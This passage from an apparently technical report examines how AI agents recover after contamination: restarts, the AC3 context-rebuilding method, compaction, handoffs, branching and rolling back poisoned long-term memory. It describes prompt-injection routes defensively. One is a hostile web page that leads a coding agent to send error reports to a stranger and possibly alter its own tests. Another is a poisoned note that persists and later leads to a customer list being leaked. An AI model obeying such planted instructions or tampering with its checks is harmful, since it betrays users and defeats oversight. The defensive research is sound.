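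Loci needs a complete list of the things the user might want, and it assumes the user doesn't change their mind. In the tests, the answers to its checks were also always correct. It starts only after a visible failure, such as a rejected flight. In Louck's backup case, the assistant understood the user and delivered a sensible comparison of backup services, so the user had no reason to reject anything. To find the hostile page, the harness would have to trace the saved note back to its source, using the kind of record that MemLineage keeps.

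## What should survive a restart?

In Shnaidman's experiment, deleting the conversation restored all 14 combinations of model and benchmark, while asking the model to ignore the false claim restored two. Deletion also lost nothing, because the test program could ask the same complete question again. Most real work is harder to start over. Suppose the assistant in Louck's backup case has read thirty web pages when the harness detects that one is hostile. By then, the user has said that the data must stay in the country and that the budget is £200 a month, and the assistant has ruled out nine services. A restart that keeps nothing loses all of that. But if the harness keeps the assistant's summary of its work, that summary may reintroduce the hostile instruction.

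### What the harness can carry over

| What the harness keeps | What this preserves | How contamination can return |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own messages | The request and its constraints | The user stated something false or pasted in hostile text |
| Files that pass their tests | Finished work | The tests don't cover the harmful part |
| A summary by the model | Findings and decisions | The summary repeats a false claim as a finding |
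| Long-term memory | Knowledge from earlier sessions | The agent saved a poisoned note before the restart |

When the contamination came from a web page, the user's messages are the safest thing to keep, because the page can't alter them. They are less safe when the user was the source. In Shnaidman's experiment, keeping every user message would have preserved both the false claim and the request to ignore it.

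Passing tests show only that a file does what the tests check. If a hostile page persuades a coding agent to send a program's error reports to a stranger's server, every test of the program's calculations may still pass. The agent may also have written or changed the tests. The harness can reduce these risks by running tests written before the agent opened the page, and by comparing the files with the last version saved before then.

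### Rebuilding the task from the user's messages

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) presents Agentic Conversation Context Curation (AC3), a method for rebuilding a model's context in the middle of a conversation. Its designers, at the University of California, San Diego and Microsoft Research, were concerned with a model's own mistakes rather than with attacks. In their example, a support agent wrongly concludes that a customer has no prepaid credit, and the mistake affects a later reply even after the customer has corrected it. Deleting all the agent's earlier messages would remove the mistake, but it would also remove the record of advice the agent had already given, so it would repeat itself.

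AC3 works in three steps before the assistant replies:

1. A separate model, the analyser, reads only the user's messages and the developer's standing instructions. From these it writes a specification of the task.
2. The analyser then reads the whole conversation and lists which parts of the assistant's work agree with the specification and which conflict with it.
3. The harness edits the context in one of three ways. "Augment" adds the specification and both lists to the existing conversation. "Reset" replaces the conversation with the specification, the work that the analyser judged correct and the user's latest message. "Rewrite" has a model write a new version of the conversation around the specification.

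Augment runs on every turn after the first few, while Reset and Rewrite run only if the analyser finds a conflict. The default version, Gated Reset, also skips the first one or two turns and resets a conversation at most three times.

The analyser must not see the assistant's messages in the first step. When the researchers included them, Augment's accuracy fell from 80% to 40% on maths problems, from 53% to 11% on programming and from 32% to 8% on database queries. With no intervention, accuracy on the same tasks was 60%, 16% and 4%. Telling the analyser to use only what the user had said didn't restore the lost accuracy. These figures come from single runs on about 20 problems each, but the drops are large, and they fit the evidence that an author's account can sway a code reviewer.

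### What the rebuilt context gains and loses

The researchers tested AC3 on split-up tasks like those of Laban and colleagues, and on a simulated phone company's support line, where the agent has to run diagnostic tools:

| Test | Full conversation | Assistant's messages deleted | AC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries, GPT-5.4-mini | 56.1% | 69.2% | 75.7% (Reset) |
| Phone support, GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 0% | 57.9% (Gated Reset) |
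| Phone support, Kimi-K2.6 | 78.9% | 0% | 71.9% (Gated Reset) |

In the database test, the user's messages contained everything the assistant needed, so deleting the assistant's own attempts helped. On the support line, the results of the diagnostic tools existed only in the agent's part of the conversation. Without them, the agent repeated the same lookups until it ran out of steps. AC3 avoided this problem but still scored lower than leaving the conversation unchanged. There were only 19 support tasks, each run three times, so the difference could be due to chance.

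The database test used all 107 available conversations. On 100 programming conversations, Reset raised accuracy from 83% to 92%. The researchers also report larger gains on problems they selected because the model usually failed them, but selecting problems this way can exaggerate an improvement. On maths, the analyser had solved the problem itself and included the answer in its output in 47% of cases, and there was no measurable gain in the rest.

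Reset removes mistakes but also loses much of the correct work. The researchers inserted one false and one true statement into the assistant's side of each of 126 conversations. Reset removed the false statement in 97.6% of them, but most of the true statements disappeared too. They conclude that the benefit comes from rebuilding the task from the user's side, not from picking out the bad passages.

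On real conversations, a GPT-5-mini judge preferred replies written after a Gated Reset to those written with the full conversation 83.8% of the time. That preference may depend as much on the judge as on the replies. In another check, three other judges preferred deleting the assistant's messages to using Reset.

AC3 adds two or three model calls to every turn it analyses. On the support line this raised the cost by about 20%.

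None of these tests included a hostile web page. AC3 treats the user's messages as the truth, so a user's false claim would go into the specification. In the second step, the analyser reads the whole conversation, so that step is also exposed. When an agent uses tools, the analyser has to carry some of their results forward, and a hostile page would arrive as one of those results.

### Summaries and handoffs in long-running agents

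Compaction, which replaces a conversation with a summary, is the most common way to continue a task in a smaller context. In He's worked example, a summary of about 2,800 tokens replaced a conversation of more than 300,000. The summary kept all three main facts that were checked, but none of the three obscure figures from appendix tables. Developers can replace the standard summary instructions, for example to require the source of every figure.

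An accurate summary can preserve a mistake. The AC3 researchers told a model to condense the 107 database conversations, preserve their content and not look for errors. Accuracy with the summaries was between 47.7% and 53.3%, compared with 56.1% with the full conversation. In 340 summaries, the model never flagged an error by the assistant. Compaction that works as intended would probably also preserve a false claim from a web page, unless the instructions tell the model to question such claims.

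For some long coding tasks, Anthropic has used "context resets", in which the harness clears the whole context and starts a fresh agent with a structured handoff that describes the state of the work and the next steps. InfoQ (2026) describes one such design with separate agents for planning, writing and evaluating an application. In another Anthropic design, reported by VentureBeat, one agent sets up the project, then a coding agent makes a little progress in each session and leaves material for the next.

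Anthropic introduced resets to improve performance, not security. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early when it approached the limit of its context, which the engineers called "context anxiety". Resets fixed this, provided the handoff contained enough for the next agent to continue. Compaction didn't, because the same agent carried on with a shortened history. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* later cited these resets as an example of how assumptions about a model's weaknesses can go out of date as models improve. A better model may not need resets to prevent early stopping, but a hostile page would still stay in its context until something removed it.

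A handoff file protects against contamination only if the old agent can't write freely in it. A free-text progress report can carry a hostile instruction just as a summary can. A stricter handoff might contain the user's original request, a list of features and a pass or fail for each one, with ordinary software filling in the test results. This leaves little room for a hostile instruction, but it omits the reasons for earlier decisions.

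A fresh session with no handoff avoids that route but has to repeat the research. In He's example, reading the eight review articles again would take about 329,000 tokens. The new agent might also reach different conclusions from the same articles, and nobody would notice unless they had kept the earlier conclusions.

### Branching off before a detour

If the harness saves a conversation before a risky or irrelevant detour, it can return to that point without needing a summary. Nanjundappa and Maaheshwari (2025), in *Context Branching for LLM Conversations*, built a tool for this, modelled on the software programmers use to manage versions of their code. The user saves a checkpoint, explores an idea on a separate branch, and switches back. Nothing from the branch enters the main conversation unless the user copies it there.

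They tested the tool on 30 software problems. In each one, a developer described a problem, discussed three unrelated topics, and then asked a final question about the original problem. With the detours on separate branches, the model had 13 messages in its context instead of 31 (58% fewer). A judge rated the answers 8.67 out of 10 on average, compared with 8.46 for a single continuous conversation. The improvement came mostly from better focus and use of the earlier discussion, while the score for technical accuracy hardly changed (9.07 and 9.03). Scores improved on 20 problems, stayed the same on nine and got slightly worse on one.

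The six problems that improved most all had complicated final questions and detours from entirely different technical fields. In one, a developer asked what a small team should do first to tidy up an oversized piece of code. In the continuous conversation, the model's advice strayed into changing the database and adding live notifications, which were two of the detours.

This is weak evidence for branching as a security measure. An old version of GPT-4 both wrote and judged the answers, and the detours were distracting but not false. The researchers also knew in advance which topics were detours. A user who opens a web page doesn't know whether it is hostile, so the harness would have to open every unfamiliar page on a branch. The designer would then have to decide how much free text a finding can carry back into the main conversation, as with a quarantined reader's report.

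### One session for 89 tasks

A long history doesn't always make an agent worse. In *Beyond Compaction*, Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) compared an agent that worked through 89 unrelated computer tasks in a single session with agents that started each task fresh. The single-session agent solved 68.25% of the tasks, and the fresh agents solved 68.40%. On three other benchmarks, the two setups differed by at most three points in either direction.

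In the long session, the agent marked each stretch of its work as exploration (searching and reading) or action (editing files and running commands), and named the explorations that each action relied on. Whenever the context passed 80,000 tokens, ordinary software deleted old material in a fixed order. It deleted the oldest finished actions first, because their results were already in the files, and deleted an exploration only once every action that relied on it was gone. It never deleted the user's messages.

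Each full run used over 80 million tokens and cost about $55. Semenov and Dorofeev report that sessions held near the limit cost 20% to 70% less than sessions that grew freely. A tighter limit of about 50,000 tokens reduced the cost further, but tasks took up to twice as long because the agent had to reread what the software had deleted.

The comparison used five runs, so a loss of a few points could have gone unnoticed. In the experiments where earlier conversation did harm, Laban and colleagues left a model's failed attempts at the current task in its context, whereas in this comparison each task was given in full and was unrelated to the earlier ones. The result suggests that length alone is a poor reason to restart, as long as the harness clears out finished work.

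It provides no evidence that this kind of clearing removes contamination. Pages the agent read would normally count as exploration, which the software deletes last. When an exploration ends, the agent also writes a short description of what it learned, which the software keeps longer than the rest. In the backup case, this description could contain the hostile instruction in the assistant's own words.

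### Rolling back a poisoned memory

A restart clears the context but not long-term memory. Suppose the assistant saves ten notes a day, and one from day 3 is the poisoned advice about backups. The company finds it at the end of day 20, when the store holds 200 notes.

The company could restore a snapshot, which is a complete copy of the store from an earlier date. The snapshot from day 2 holds 20 notes, all older than the poisoned one. Restoring it discards the other 180, nearly all harmless and some important, such as a new office address the user gave on day 10. The advantage is that nobody has to work out which notes the poisoned one affected. But if the attacker also planted something on day 1 that nobody has found, the snapshot contains it.

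The alternative is to delete the poisoned note and everything derived from it. Suppose the assistant used the note on day 8 to write a checklist for buying software, and eleven later notes draw on the checklist. Deleting all 13 leaves 187 notes. This works only if the store kept a record, such as provenance labels, of which notes each new one came from.

Even with a complete record, selective deletion can destroy a lot. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a system by Ameur and colleagues that counts every source visible to the model when it wrote a memory as a source of that memory. Deleting a source also makes all the recorded descendants unreadable. In a test on ten long conversations, Ameur and colleagues deleted 1% of the turns:

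| How the model had written its memories | Derived memories erased | Question-answering score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| One summary per session | 73.0% | 27.8 → 13.8 |
| One summary per four turns | 3.8% | 31.8 → 30.7 |

A summary of a whole session depends on every turn in it, so if one turn is contaminated, the whole summary has to be discarded. Developers therefore largely determine how much a clean-up will remove when they choose how much text goes into each summary, long before anyone finds a contaminated note.

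The company could also combine the two methods by restoring the day-2 snapshot, then having the assistant reread the user's messages from days 3 to 20 and write new notes without the hostile page. This takes more model calls and works only if the harness kept the messages. Lin and colleagues describe a related method by Yao and colleagues, which restores a clean earlier state and replays the later steps without the unwanted material. It assumes that the system can reproduce those steps exactly. Another method, by Wang and colleagues, keeps whatever has independent support and recomputes only the affected steps. It improved immediate recovery and used fewer resources, but some of the faults came back later.

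A snapshot can also restore things that users have since deleted. Lin and colleagues state the requirement as

restored memory = *P*ₜ(*M*ₛ)

where *M*ₛ is the memory at the earlier time *s*, and *P*ₜ applies the deletions and access restrictions in force at the present time *t*. If an employee told the assistant on day 10 to forget a home address that it had saved on day 1, the restored store has to leave the address out.

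The company should then check that the poisoned advice is gone. Asking the agent a normal question about backups may not be enough. MemCut, a benchmark that Lin and colleagues discuss, tests separately whether an agent finds deleted information through its usual search and whether a model can recover it from the surviving records. The advice may also remain in the plans or summaries of a running session, so the company needs to restart any session that loaded the note.

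### What a restart can't undo

If the assistant sent the customer list to a stranger on day 15, no change to its context or memory can get the list back. The company has to tell its customers, replace any leaked passwords, and repair files on other systems one by one. Lin and colleagues note that ChronoMem, a system for restoring snapshots of an agent's memory, does not cover effects outside the memory store.

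A restart can add to the damage by removing the agent's record of what it did. An agent that has forgotten paying an invoice may pay it again. The harness should therefore keep its own log of completed actions and give the relevant entries to the new session. For example, an entry could record which account was paid and when, but leave out the text of the invoice, which could contain an instruction. Lin and colleagues mention a design by Rahman and Kim in which an agent may skip repeating a check only if the trusted software that ran it left a receipt.

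The hostile page is also still online. A new session with the same request will probably run a similar search and may open the same page. Blocking its address helps until the attacker publishes the text somewhere else. As Lin and colleagues point out, erasing a stored record is a different problem from preventing an agent from acquiring the same information through a tool, and the two need different measures.

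### When to restart

A harness could restart an agent on a schedule, such as every night or after every fifty tool calls. This works without detecting hostile text, which can't stay in the context for longer than the interval. But a restart may interrupt a task, which makes a handoff necessary, and the hostile text may already have done damage. Schedules based on length can also miss short conversations. The AC3 researchers tested MT-OSC, a method that condenses older messages once a conversation is long enough, on the 107 database conversations. It edited only six of them, although the assistant's misunderstandings often began early.

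Restarting at the end of a task is less disruptive, because the finished work is in files and the next request hasn't arrived. When the tasks are unrelated, the results of Semenov and Dorofeev suggest that a restart has little effect on accuracy, so an operator could add one for security without losing much. But in a small case study of related tasks on the Linux kernel, the same researchers had an agent add a feature and then build a second one on top of it. After compaction between the two tasks, the agent had lost details of the first feature and had to search the code for them again. A fresh session would have the same problem. Restarting between tasks also doesn't help an agent that spends a whole week on one task.

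Restarting only when something seems wrong avoids these drawbacks the rest of the time, but it depends on detecting problems reliably. AC3's analyser reported a problem on 94% to 99% of the turns it examined in the conversations based on Laban's tasks, so waiting for its warning was almost the same as resetting every time. In the backup case, however, the assistant did nothing suspicious until weeks after it had read the page. Clearer reasons to restart include an approver blocking an action or a user correcting a fact. Ordinary software should trigger the restart after such events, since a contaminated agent may see no reason to. The software should also store the old context where the agent can't load it, because someone may need it to find the page that caused the contamination.
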